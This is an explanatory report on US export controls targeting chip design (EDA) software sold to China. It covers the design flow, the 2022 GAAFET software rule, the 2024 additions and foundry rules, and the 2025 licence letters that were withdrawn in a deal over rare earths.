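# US export controls on chip design software as a supply-chain chokepoint

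## What chip design software does and why it was called a chokepoint

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software, with some specialised hardware, that engineers use to design, simulate and check computer chips. Three companies sell most of it. Synopsys and Cadence are American. Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, is a US business that the German industrial group Siemens bought in 2017. *EDA Market Primer*, by the industry analysts Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), puts the three companies' combined world share at more than 85%.

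Chinese chip designers depend on the same software suppliers as everyone else, and the US government has tried to use that dependence to slow Chinese chip design. It requires export licences for some sales, and a supplier cannot lawfully make those sales without one. In August 2022 it imposed a licence requirement on software for one new type of transistor. In May 2025 it imposed a broader requirement, which it withdrew that July. Both measures assume that electronic design automation (EDA) software is a chokepoint, meaning that advanced chips require it, China cannot make it well itself, and only the United States and its allies supply it.

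### From specification to layout file

Up to the 1970s, chips had few components and engineers drew them by hand, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A flagship chip today has 50 to 200 billion transistors, too many for any team to draw or check by hand.

Work on a digital chip, such as a phone processor, starts with a specification of what the chip must do inside the product, how fast it must do it, and how much power it can use. Software matters less at this stage than at any later one.

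Engineers then describe the logic in a hardware description language, usually Verilog or VHDL, in a style called register transfer level (RTL). A register is a small store that holds a value between ticks of the chip's clock, and RTL specifies what moves between registers on each tick. For example, one line might set register C to the sum of registers A and B. The code resembles a computer program, but *How a chip is designed*, an online explainer, notes that it describes a circuit rather than carrying out a task. Teams rarely write all of the code themselves. They license ready-made blocks, or core IP, from firms such as Arm, Synopsys and Cadence.

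The team tests the description before going further. A simulator applies test inputs to the RTL, and engineers compare the outputs with the specification. To test a whole processor, they load the design onto an emulator, a large machine that reproduces the chip's behaviour much faster than a simulator running on ordinary computers. This verification continues alongside the later steps and takes 60 to 70% of design time, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

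Synthesis turns the RTL description into a circuit. The tool selects standard cells, which are small circuits such as a logic gate or a one-bit store, from a library suited to the manufacturing process of the foundry, the company that will make the chip. It then connects the cells so that they perform the computation described in the RTL. For example, the tool can implement the sum of A and B as a small, slow adder or a larger, faster one, depending on the clock speed the engineers have set.

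Place-and-route software positions every cell on the silicon and connects the cells with wires in the metal layers above. Moving two cells apart makes room for a third but lengthens the wire between them, which delays the signal. Teams repeat place-and-route dozens of times over two or three months.

Once the wires have real lengths, the timing check becomes realistic. At 3 GHz a clock tick lasts about 333 picoseconds. A signal that leaves register A has to pass through the adder and the wires and settle at register C within that time, and for every such path the software computes the slack:

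slack = clock period − (delay through cells + delay along wires + settling time at the receiving register)

If the cells take 210 picoseconds, the wires 95 and the settling 40, the slack is −12 picoseconds, and the chip would store wrong values at that speed. The engineers then revise the placement or the RTL. The software repeats the calculation for different combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature, with five to seven combinations for a 28 nm process and 20 to 30 or more for a 3 nm one. These labels name successive generations of manufacturing process, or nodes. Companion tools check that the voltage does not sag where many transistors switch at once.

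The final two checks are on the layout itself. One compares every shape with the foundry's design rules, such as the smallest gap allowed between two wires; at 3 nm there are more than 25,000 rules. The other derives the circuit the shapes would form and confirms that it matches the intended one. The team then sends the layout to the foundry as a GDSII file. Engineers call the whole sequence the RTL-to-GDSII flow, and on advanced processes it takes 12 to 24 months.

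Chip designers are cautious about their tools because mistakes are expensive. Software developers can release a fix, but *From Code to Silicon* (2024), a course primer from Harvard Edge, treats chip design decisions as irrevocable. At the leading edge, a set of masks, the plates used to print the circuit pattern onto silicon, costs about $40 million. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a second attempt costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the chip by six to twelve months. A rival tool therefore has to predict correctly how silicon from a particular factory will behave, which is harder than producing a plausible circuit.

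### What ties a customer to its supplier

The foundry supplies the data for that prediction in a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that the EDA tools load. Each kit contains the design rules and transistor models for one chipmaker's manufacturing process at one node. Samsung cannot simply manufacture a layout made for the N5 process of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), because the two companies' cells, rules and delays all differ. Kleinhans (2022) explains in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* that EDA suppliers work closely with the foundries because they have to model each new process precisely enough for their software to simulate it.

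Kundojjala and colleagues say that joint work begins about 24 months before production. The foundries also specify which tools customers must use for the final checks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel name Siemens's Calibre for physical verification. ABI Research reported that TSMC worked with Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys in September 2025 to certify its latest design flows. A Chinese firm that wrote a checker as good as Calibre would still need the foundry to accept its results.

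The terms of sale also tie customers to the supplier. The software runs only with a licence key, a code from the supplier that unlocks it for a set customer and period. (This differs from an export licence, which the government grants to the supplier.) Under older contracts, customers bought the software permanently and paid 15 to 20% of the price each year for maintenance. In a bad year, many skipped that payment and kept using an old version. Most contracts now run for a fixed term with updates included in the fee, and a customer that stops paying loses access to the software.

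A cut-off can therefore take effect in stages. Updates and engineering support can stop immediately, while installed software keeps running until its key expires. That software gradually becomes outdated, because a new process needs a new PDK and usually a tool version that supports it. This would affect a company designing for a mature process much later than one moving to the newest node.

### Export licensing before August 2022

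The US government controls these sales under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that can also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. Each item on its Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The exporter uses that number, along with the destination, the customer and the intended use, to determine whether it needs a licence.

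Much ordinary EDA software, which the regulations call ECAD (electronic computer-aided design), falls under ECCN 3D991, where the 3 stands for electronics and the D for software. Related design technology falls under 3E991. Khan (2020) points out in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* that both codes carry restrictions for a small number of countries with an "anti-terrorism" designation, and that China is not one of them. Less sensitive items fall under EAR99, the residual class for items that the regulations cover but the control list does not name. Exporters had argued over whether a stricter code, 3D003, covered EDA software. By 2020 the accepted reading was that it did not, and an ordinary Chinese chip company could buy the software without an export licence.

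Such openness was normal at the time. Even for items on the control list, 97.9% of US exports to China by value ($22.1 billion) went without a licence in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

BIS restricts exports to particular customers through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to send items under the EAR, including EDA software. It added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019 and said it would presumptively refuse licence applications. Synopsys then stopped sending Huawei software updates and design IP. Khan concluded that this kept Huawei from developing the most advanced designs, and he quoted a representative of Empyrean, China's leading EDA firm, admitting that it could not fill the gap. His source was a news report from the end of May 2019, which is good evidence of how quickly a supplier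 can withdraw support but weak evidence of any lasting effect on Huawei's chips.

### The case for calling EDA a chokepoint

Khan and colleagues used the word chokepoint only for items that advanced chip production requires, that only the United States and its allies produce, and in which China has low, minimal or no capability. They examined each segment of the supply chain and assigned each firm to the country of its headquarters. Their figures are for 2019 unless otherwise noted.

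EDA was one of the smallest segments, contributing 1.5% of the value of the supply chain. US firms held 96% of it, a larger share than any country had in any other segment. World sales were $6.8 billion, and the Chinese share was 0.5%. The market has grown considerably since. Kundojjala and colleagues put the three big suppliers' combined revenue at around $16 billion in 2025, although their total includes core IP and simulation software that the CSET figure leaves out.

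The 96% US share must count Mentor Graphics as American, two years after its sale to the German group Siemens, because the table gives Europe none of the EDA market. Mentor had about 15% of the market according to the company shares that Khan and colleagues cite, so counting it as German would lower the US figure to roughly 80%. Counting it as American is more useful for export control, because BIS has jurisdiction over US-origin software regardless of who owns the company.

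China also had far fewer EDA engineers. About 1,500 worked in the country, most for foreign companies, and China's own EDA firms employed about 300. Synopsys alone had more than 5,000. Empyrean's tools could reportedly handle a complete design flow, but only for certain analog and mixed-signal chips. Other Chinese tools covered small parts of the flow, and most did not support processes at 14 nm or below.

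To close this gap, Chinese suppliers needed process data as well as more engineers. Intel, Samsung and TSMC gave the leading US suppliers preferential access to each new process while it was still in development. Chinese suppliers might get the data later, incomplete or with too little support. Khan and colleagues argued that as long as this continued, Chinese suppliers could not support designs at leading-edge nodes or compete with the top US firms. If they were right, part of the leverage lies in Taiwan and South Korea, because TSMC and Samsung could weaken the chokepoint by giving Chinese suppliers the same access and support they give Synopsys.

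According to the report, Chinese startups had already attracted executives and engineers from the US leaders, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was paying for open-source tools that designers anywhere could use. Chinese suppliers have grown since, so the 2019 numbers are a baseline but don't describe the present market.

A high market share gives lasting leverage only if competitors cannot easily take it away. Kleinhans, a technology policy researcher in Berlin, examined why competitors had failed to do so for about two decades. Suppliers spend more than 35% of revenue on research and development, which only a company with large sales can afford. A newcomer usually focuses on one of the more than 40 steps in the design process, or on one kind of chip, and if it does well, a larger supplier tends to buy it. Synopsys alone had acquired more than 100 companies, business units or technologies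 by 2022. Engineers dislike learning a new program from scratch. Changing one tool also forces a team to rerun every later step, which helps explain why, according to figures from Kundojjala and colleagues, the suppliers keep at least 95% of their customers for core tools each year.

Kleinhans suggests that foundries likely have their own incentive to prefer few partners, since each extra supplier means another set of tools to match to every new process. Kleinhans does not document this incentive, but it fits the preferential access that the CSET report describes.

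He expected no Chinese competitor to cover the entire design flow for cutting-edge chips before 2030, but thought Chinese alternatives for single steps or simpler chips were very likely to arrive sooner. That makes EDA a chokepoint for advanced digital chips in the medium term, and much less of one for analog or power chips. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* found that the United States still dominated chip design and EDA in 2025, though its share was slowly declining.

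### What Khan recommended

The companion policy brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), listed EDA as a chokepoint to which China had uncontrolled access, but Khan put most of his emphasis on other measures. His first aim was to slow the building of advanced chip factories in China, mainly by withholding manufacturing equipment and materials.

As part of that plan, Khan wanted to stop US EDA suppliers from receiving PDKs from Chinese foundries and developing software for their advanced processes. A factory is useless if nobody can design chips for it, however good its machines are. But Khan saw that export law governs what a US company sends out, and a foundry might hand over its data without the supplier sharing anything in return, so other legal tools might be necessary.

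He advised considering denying the software to Chinese chip designers only if joint efforts with allies on equipment and materials failed, because it could cost US suppliers revenue. This measure is closer to what Washington later attempted. He had fewer reservations about a third measure, barring advanced foundries from giving Chinese EDA firms the PDKs for their newest processes, at around 10 nm and below. That would hold back Chinese tools at almost no cost to American or allied companies.

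If the government did restrict sales to chip designers, Khan thought the restriction should cover only software for state-of-the-art nodes with features specific to complex or security-relevant chips, such as those for training leading AI systems, or only the customers designing such chips. He doubted how well even this would work, because Chinese companies already had copies of many tools on their own computers and could pirate them.

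## The August 2022 rule on software for gate-all-around chips

In August 2022 BIS adopted a restriction about as narrow as the one Khan had been willing to consider for chip designers. It targeted one type of transistor, the gate-all-around field-effect transistor (GAAFET), rather than complex or security-relevant chips. A supplier needs a licence only for software "specially designed" for circuits that use GAAFETs, and BIS was unsure which products that covered.

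### Why BIS picked this transistor

A transistor is a switch. Current runs through a short strip of silicon, the channel, and an electrode called the gate turns it on and off. In older, flat transistors, the gate sat on top of the channel. As channels became shorter, the gate lost control of the silicon furthest from it, and current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. The FinFET, which chipmakers adopted in the 2010s, stands the channel up as a fin and wraps the gate around three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, or GAAFET, the channel consists of thin sheets or wires, usually stacked, and the gate surrounds each one.

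The new shape also changes how designers adjust a transistor's strength, which depends on how much silicon surface the gate covers. On a hypothetical fin 50 nm high and 6 nm thick, the gate covers 50 + 6 + 50 = 106 nm of the perimeter, and a designer who needs more current has to add a whole fin. On three stacked sheets, each 30 nm wide and 5 nm thick, the gate covers 3 × 2 × (30 + 5) = 210 nm. The foundry can offer wider or narrower sheets, so designers can adjust the current in smaller steps.

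In *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security called gate-all-around designs key to reaching 3 nm and below. It cited lower leakage, more current from the multiple channels, and chips that run 50% faster than those in "bulk technologies". That comparison appears to be with flat transistors, so it overstates the gain over the FinFETs that a 3 nm chip would otherwise use. Faster, more efficient and radiation-hardened circuits were of military interest, for example for defence satellites. In *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association also expected gate-all-around transistors to enter the most advanced designs over the next decade, as it became prohibitive to shrink FinFETs further.

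### From Wassenaar to the Federal Register

The United States adopted this control after agreeing to it with other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that sets common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. At their December 2021 plenary meeting, the members agreed by consensus to add design software for GAAFET circuits, and each government then had to write the new entry into its own law. The group includes Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Taiwan. A shared entry makes it harder for a supplier in another member state to take over a sale that the United States has blocked, which is relevant to Siemens EDA because its parent company is German.

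The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the entry under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises it to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. BIS decided that four of the items agreed in December 2021 met that standard and published controls on them first. The four were the software, two semiconductor materials (gallium oxide and diamond) and a combustion technology for gas turbines. BIS issued the remaining Wassenaar changes in a February 2023 rule.

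The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the four controls on 12 August 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine* (2022). It published the rule on 15 August, and three of the controls took effect that day. BIS's technical advisory committees wanted industry to have a chance to comment on the software control, so BIS took comments until 14 September and delayed the new control list entry, ECCN 3D006, until 14 October.

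### What 3D006 covers

3D006 covers ECAD software that is "specially designed" for developing integrated circuits with any GAAFET structure and is also specially designed either to take a design from RTL to the GDSII layout file or to optimise power or timing rules. A program for GAAFET circuits that did neither, such as one that only displayed finished layouts, would not be covered.

The legal definition depends on the shape of the transistor, which must have one common gate surrounding every channel element, whether sheet or wire. BIS justified the control by pointing to 3 nm and below, but the entry has no nanometre figure. It would therefore cover software for a GAAFET chip on a larger process node and exclude software for even the smallest FinFET chip.

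BIS controls the software for national security reasons under a column of its country chart that includes China and most other countries that are not close allies. A separate anti-terrorism column adds a few destinations. The Strategic Trade Authorization exception can replace individual licences for allied and partner countries, but not for China. The TSR (technology and software under restriction) exception is not available for this software. TSR never applied to China, so its absence mainly affects customers in places such as Taiwan and Singapore.

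### One tool and two process design kits

The term "specially designed" is difficult to interpret. Under the EAR's general definition, software is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the control list entry. Paragraph (b)(3) excludes software that matches the function and performance of something already in production for use with uncontrolled or lightly controlled items, and paragraph (b)(4) excludes software that its maker developed for use with both controlled and uncontrolled items.

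Suppose a supplier sells a general place-and-route tool to a phone-chip company in Shanghai, which uses it with a foundry's process design kit to design a FinFET chip. Nothing in the tool is specific to GAAFETs, so it falls under 3D991 and the supplier needs no export licence to sell it to an ordinary Chinese customer.

A year later the company obtains a GAAFET process design kit (PDK) and loads it into the same installation. The kit adds new design rules and transistor models but doesn't change the program. BIS wrote in the rule that 3D006 applies to a specially designed tool whether a supplier exports it with a PDK or separately. If a PDK doesn't affect whether a controlled tool is controlled, it should not make an uncontrolled tool controlled. On this reading, which is not a ruling by BIS, the company could design a GAAFET chip with software that never needed a licence.

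In practice a new process usually requires a new version of the tool, so whether the rule applies depends on what the supplier has added. An update might, for example, speed up slow paths by swapping in cells with wider sheets. That optimises timing for a GAAFET circuit, so 3D006 would seem to cover it. But the same routine might also choose between FinFET cells with two fins and cells with three. The supplier could then argue that it had written one product for both kinds of transistor and that paragraph (b)(4) released it. That argument would be weaker if the supplier sold the sheet-width routine as a separate GAAFET module, although the customer would get the same capability.

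BIS acknowledged that suppliers build ECAD software around capabilities rather than types of chip, and that proprietary information could make the "specially designed" requirements "difficult to ascertain". It asked industry which features were particularly suited to GAAFET circuits, and suggested considering synthesis, placement and routing, clock distribution, power and heat, signal integrity, and analysis across many operating conditions. It also wanted help reviewing licence applications and drafting future Wassenaar proposals.

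The companies mostly replied with questions of their own, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022). Synopsys asked BIS to confirm that paragraphs (b)(3) and (b)(4) could release EDA software from 3D006. In a joint comment, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens asked how the test applied to software used for both GAAFET and other circuits, the problem in the place-and-route example. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, pointed out that the European Union has no standard definition of "specially designed". Member states might therefore read the same Wassenaar entry differently.

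BIS published the control two months before it took effect, without knowing which software features it covered. A month later, the three big suppliers' working group still treated the existence of a covered product as hypothetical. It estimated that the suppliers had 5,000 to 10,000 corporate customers worldwide, which might need licences "when and if such 'specially designed' software is identified". The group also warned that pirated copies of design software keep all its essential capabilities and that their users may ignore export rules.

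These companies had a commercial interest in a narrow reading of 3D006. If BIS fully accepted their view of the releases, the entry might cover very little, because a supplier normally develops its main tools for many processes at once. Under the opposite reading, a modest GAAFET feature could bring a whole mainstream tool under control. *The Commerce Control List* on the eCFR does not resolve the question. On 12 August 2026, four years after the rule, 3D006 still had the same tests and reasons for control, and TSR was still unavailable.

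### Chips on the other side of the line

Samsung and TSMC adopted GAAFETs at different nodes. Samsung began making 3 nm chips with them in June 2022. TSMC, the world's largest foundry, kept FinFETs for its whole 3 nm family and moved to GAAFETs only with its 2 nm process, which entered volume production in late 2025. So for more than three years after the rule, a designer could use TSMC's most advanced process without GAAFET software.

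Xiaomi did so with the XRING O1, a phone processor that the Chinese company introduced in May 2025. The chip has 19 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it on its second-generation 3 nm process. That is a FinFET process, so software for designing the chip fell outside 3D006. BIS could control such design work only through the broader requirement it imposed the same month. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell AI processors are also made on FinFET processes, and a Chinese company designing a rival to either would not have needed 3D006 software.

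The rule makes more sense as preparation for the next generation of chips, when every leading foundry uses GAAFETs. It is hard to establish whether the rule has held back any Chinese company so far. There appears to be no public case of 3D006 stopping or delaying a Chinese GAAFET design, but BIS does not publish its decisions on individual licence applications, so a refusal could stay secret. A designer may also have avoided GAAFETs for other reasons, such as the cost of the process or doubts about Samsung's yields. However, in July 2023 the chip analysis firm TechInsights reported finding Samsung's 3 nm GAAFET process in a bitcoin-mining chip from MicroBT, a Chinese company. MicroBT may well have finished the design before October 2022, so the chip does not prove that the control failed.

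### New software provisions in 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later added controls that avoid some of these difficulties, most of them in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The table combines these controls with the older entries and with the licence requirements in the eCFR's *Regional stability* as of June 2026.

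| Provision | Software | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|
| 3D991 | Much ordinary EDA software | Not for ordinary customers and uses |
| 3D006 (2022) | Specially designed for GAAFET circuits, within the limits above | Yes |
| 3D907 (September 2024) | Reconstructs a chip's layout or circuit from electron microscope images | Yes, as for other destinations |
| 3D992.b (December 2024) | Combines several dies in one package, with floor planning and joint design or simulation of die and package | Yes |
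| 3D993.b (December 2024) | For chips whose makers use multipatterning | Only for companies with a "Footnote 5" mark on the Entity List |
| Section 744.23(a)(2)(iii) (December 2024) | Any ECAD software under the EAR | When the supplier knows the customer will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in China |

Multipatterning prints one layer of a chip in several passes, which lets a factory make finer features than its lithography machines could print in a single pass. BIS marks companies with Footnote 5 when it believes they support, or could support, advanced chip production in China. Neither 3D992.b nor 3D993.b uses the phrase "specially designed". For software that combines dies, BIS listed the functions a product must have. A supplier can check for those functions more easily than it can determine whether a feature is specific to one type of transistor.

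Section 744.23 covers FinFET designs as well as GAAFET ones, because its definition of advanced logic chips starts at the 16/14 nm generation. BIS described the new paragraph as a clarification of an existing restriction. The paragraph applies only if the supplier knows that a factory in China, or in another country on the same US arms-embargo list, will make the chip. Neither this paragraph nor 3D006 therefore covers a Chinese company's FinFET design for TSMC, but the paragraph does cover the same company's design for a 7 nm line in Shanghai.

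Under the December 2024 rule, BIS also now classifies a licence key under the same code as the software it unlocks, even if the key only renews existing access. BIS named ECAD tools as one reason for the change. If an export licence becomes necessary after the original sale, the supplier needs one to provide the next key, even though the customer already has the software. A new restriction can therefore take effect for customers on fixed-term contracts at their next renewal.

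GAAFET chips require process technology as well as software, and in September 2024 BIS created ECCN 3E905 for the technology that factories use to develop and produce GAAFET structures. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had not defined a "wafer production facility", so the newer entry also posed a classification problem.

### Control at the foundry

A customer that has the software still needs someone to make the chip. The EAR's foreign direct product rules give the US government jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods if their makers used US technology, software or tools. Each rule covers only particular combinations of product, destination, user or use.

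The Entity List cut Huawei off from US suppliers in 2019, but TSMC could still manufacture chips that Huawei had designed. In May 2020, and more broadly that August, BIS extended its jurisdiction to foreign-made chips for Huawei if they were the direct product of specified US software or technology, or came from a plant with equipment derived from it. The specified software included 3D991, so design software that most Chinese companies could buy freely became one of the grounds for controlling a chip made in Taiwan. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and said it would ship nothing to the company after 14 September 2020. TSMC's withdrawal is much clearer evidence of an effect than anything available for 3D006, the August 2022 control, though US factory equipment contributed to it as well as software.

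A related provision covers AI chip designs from other Chinese companies. If a company headquartered in China uses software subject to the EAR to create production data for a controlled AI chip, it needs a US licence to send that data from China to certain foreign countries. As of June 2026, the requirement did not apply to two groups of partner countries, which include South Korea and Taiwan. The US therefore has to rely mainly on its control over the finished chip for the most important foundries.

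That leaves the foundry to judge what a chip is for. Under a January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful AI processors, and is designed for data centres. The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and its packaging meets set conditions. Xiaomi's phone processor, with 19 billion transistors, would have been well below the limit.

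The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect as an interim rule on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027. The rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is located in a destination, such as China, where advanced AI chips can't be sent without a licence. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the affected routes are for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, and they depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese company may therefore be free to buy the software for a FinFET chip, but the foundry may still need a US licence to deliver the chip.

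## The 2025 licence requirement for China and its withdrawal

The August 2022 rule left ordinary Chinese companies free to buy software for designing FinFET chips. In May 2025, without publishing a rule, BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed an export licence to supply ordinary design software to anyone in China. It withdrew the requirement on 2 July, 40 days after its letter to Cadence, as part of a trade deal. In return, China was to approve exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as wind turbines and jet aircraft.

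### An earlier proposal to license every sale

Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans, had asked for much the same requirement four years earlier. They wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 13 April 2021, asking her to require US suppliers to obtain a licence before exporting any EDA product to China (Freifeld, *U.S. China hawks seek to cut sales of chipmaking tools to Beijing*, 2021).

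The main example in McCaul and Cotton's letter, reproduced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*, was Phytium, an ostensibly civilian Chinese chip designer. The Washington Post had reported that Phytium used American EDA software to design chips for supercomputers at a military-run centre for hypersonic weapons research. The centre had been on the Entity List for more than two decades, but BIS added Phytium only after the report. McCaul and Cotton concluded that controls on named customers could not work in China, because the government's policy there is to erase the line between civilian and military industry. They argued that any company that took state money to buy the software could be made to work for the military.

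The Phytium case shows that BIS can list a customer too late, but it is weaker evidence for licensing every sale. To review thousands of applications, BIS would need to know which buyers had hidden military ties, the information it lacked about Phytium. Refusing every application instead would also block sales to companies that design chips for washing machines. The Biden administration kept ordinary EDA software largely uncontrolled and adopted the narrow GAAFET rule the following year.

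### Letters in place of a rule

BIS can impose a licence requirement by notifying an exporter directly, in what trade lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The exporter must then comply as if the requirement were in the published regulations. Such letters have usually concerned particular customers. In November 2021, for example, BIS wrote to Cadence about its customer Central South CAD Center. According to the Justice Department, BIS had determined there was an unacceptable risk of the centre acting as a front for NUDT, a Chinese military university, or otherwise helping it get round licence requirements.

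The May 2025 letters treated China itself as the risk. Kirkland & Ellis's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* called this a novel use of such letters, though there were precedents. It mentions an April 2025 letter that restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia had also disclosed an August 2022 letter that required licences to send its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Those earlier letters covered a few powerful processors, while the EDA letters covered tools for designing almost any chip, including simple ones made with old manufacturing processes.

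Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the terms of the company's letter, dated 23 May. Cadence needed a licence for software and technology under ECCNs 3D991 and 3E991 in any transaction with a party located in China or with a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world. The requirement applied to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" that the items would reach a military use or user in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025).

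Under these terms, a customer's location mattered more than its nationality. Cadence needed a licence to supply an American chip company's design office in Shanghai, but the requirement did not cover sales to a Chinese company's civilian office in Singapore, provided that nobody in China was a party to the sale.

The requirement covered much more software than 3D006. The letters applied to 3D991 software for any type of transistor, so BIS did not have to establish whether a feature was specially designed for GAAFET circuits. Tools for a FinFET phone processor such as Xiaomi's XRING O1 now needed a licence, as did tools for much older designs. But 3D006 binds every exporter and applies to many countries besides China, whereas an "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it. A smaller American supplier without a letter could still lawfully sell 3D991 software to an ordinary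 Chinese customer.

The suppliers learned of the requirement at different times. Siemens said that BIS had informed the industry on Friday 23 May, according to the Financial Times article *Donald Trump orders US chip software suppliers to stop selling to China*, published the following week. But Synopsys (2025) reported receiving its letter on 29 May, and it suspended the financial forecasts for the quarter and full year that it had issued the day before.

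### What customers and suppliers lost

Synopsys told its staff in China on 30 May that, on its initial reading, the restrictions "broadly prohibit the sales of our products and services in China". The Taipei Times (2025), citing Reuters, reported that the company was blocking sales and deliveries and taking no new orders until it received clarification.

By mid-June Synopsys had resumed sales of non-core hardware and intellectual property, which let it support some existing customers. Its key EDA tools remained unavailable and it could not take on new customers, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), which also relied on Reuters. The first stoppage therefore seems to have been wider than the letter required. A supplier that risks penalties for an unlawful sale has good reason to halt sales before studying the classification codes.

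Software already installed on customers' computers in China kept running. Kirkland's lawyers advised that the letters did not affect those installations but did bar updates, patches and other services. The harm to a design team therefore depended on what stage its work had reached. A team halfway through placing and routing a chip, with a licence key valid until December, could carry on, but one that found a fault in the timing software a week before sending its layout to the foundry could not get the correction.

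A customer whose key expired in June was worse off, because under the December 2024 rule on keys the supplier would have needed an export licence to renew it. Cadence wrote in July that it was restoring access for affected customers. Some had evidently lost access, but the company did not specify whether to the programs themselves, new versions or technical support.

None of these accounts names a Chinese company that had to delay a chip. Forty days is short compared with the 12 to 24 months an advanced design takes, and a team waiting for a patch can often work on another part of the chip. The episode is poor evidence of what a permanent cut-off would do, because most of the damage would come later.

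According to the Financial Times article, Synopsys had almost $1 billion in sales to China in its 2024 financial year, about 16% of its revenue, and Cadence had $550 million, or 12%. On the Wednesday when news of the restrictions broke, Synopsys shares fell 9.6% and Cadence shares 10.7%.

If sales in China had been spread evenly over the year and had stopped completely, Synopsys would have lost roughly $90 million in sales in the 34 days after its letter, and Cadence roughly $60 million in 40 days. The permanent loss could be smaller, since customers may have signed their contracts later, or larger if some started designs with other suppliers' products. In September 2025 Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China and contributed to weak sales of core IP. He also blamed problems at a large foundry customer and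 some of the company's own product decisions.

### The exchange for rare earths

On 12 May 2025, in Geneva, the United States and China agreed to roll back most of their new tariffs for 90 days, but they were soon in dispute over exports. According to Marine Link's *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025), US officials complained that China had broken its commitments on rare earths. China objected to a US warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls.

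Besides EDA software, the Commerce Department then restricted jet engines for the Chinese aircraft maker COMAC, equipment for nuclear power plants, and ethane, a gas used to make plastics. On 28 May a spokesperson said the department was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China, and that in some cases it had suspended licences or added requirements during the review. Sources told reporters to expect more restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025).

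China treated the software restriction as a breach of the Geneva agreement. The Associated Press reported that Beijing complained about it on 2 June, along with the AI chip guidance and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas (Bodeen, 2025). Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian repeated the complaint the next day and named "blocking EDA sales" among the American measures (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 3, 2025*, 2025).

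Presidents Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. As the talks opened, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said he expected that, after a handshake, the United States would ease export controls and China would release rare earths "in volume". Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) also reports that he ruled out concessions on Nvidia's most powerful chips, in which he included the H20. He estimated that China controlled about 90% of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and said that slow deliveries could disrupt American production.

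The two sides announced a framework at the end of the talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the US would lift measures when China approved the rare-earth licences, but did not specify which ones (Lawless and Moritsugu, *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute*, 2025). In a social media post quoted by the consultancy Trivium China (2025), Trump said that China would supply magnets and rare earths "up front". The software restriction stayed in place for three more weeks.

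Lutnick was more explicit on 26 June, after the two governments had signed the terms. He told Bloomberg that China would deliver rare earths and then "we'll take down our countermeasures". *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent* (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025) listed chip software, ethane and jet engines among those countermeasures. American companies were still waiting for Beijing to approve their shipments.

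The Chinese commerce ministry described the same exchange on 27 June. It said China would review and approve applications to export eligible controlled items, and the United States would remove a series of restrictions "accordingly" (CGTN, *China, U.S. confirm details on framework to implement Geneva trade talks consensus*, 2025). The statement named neither rare earths nor EDA.

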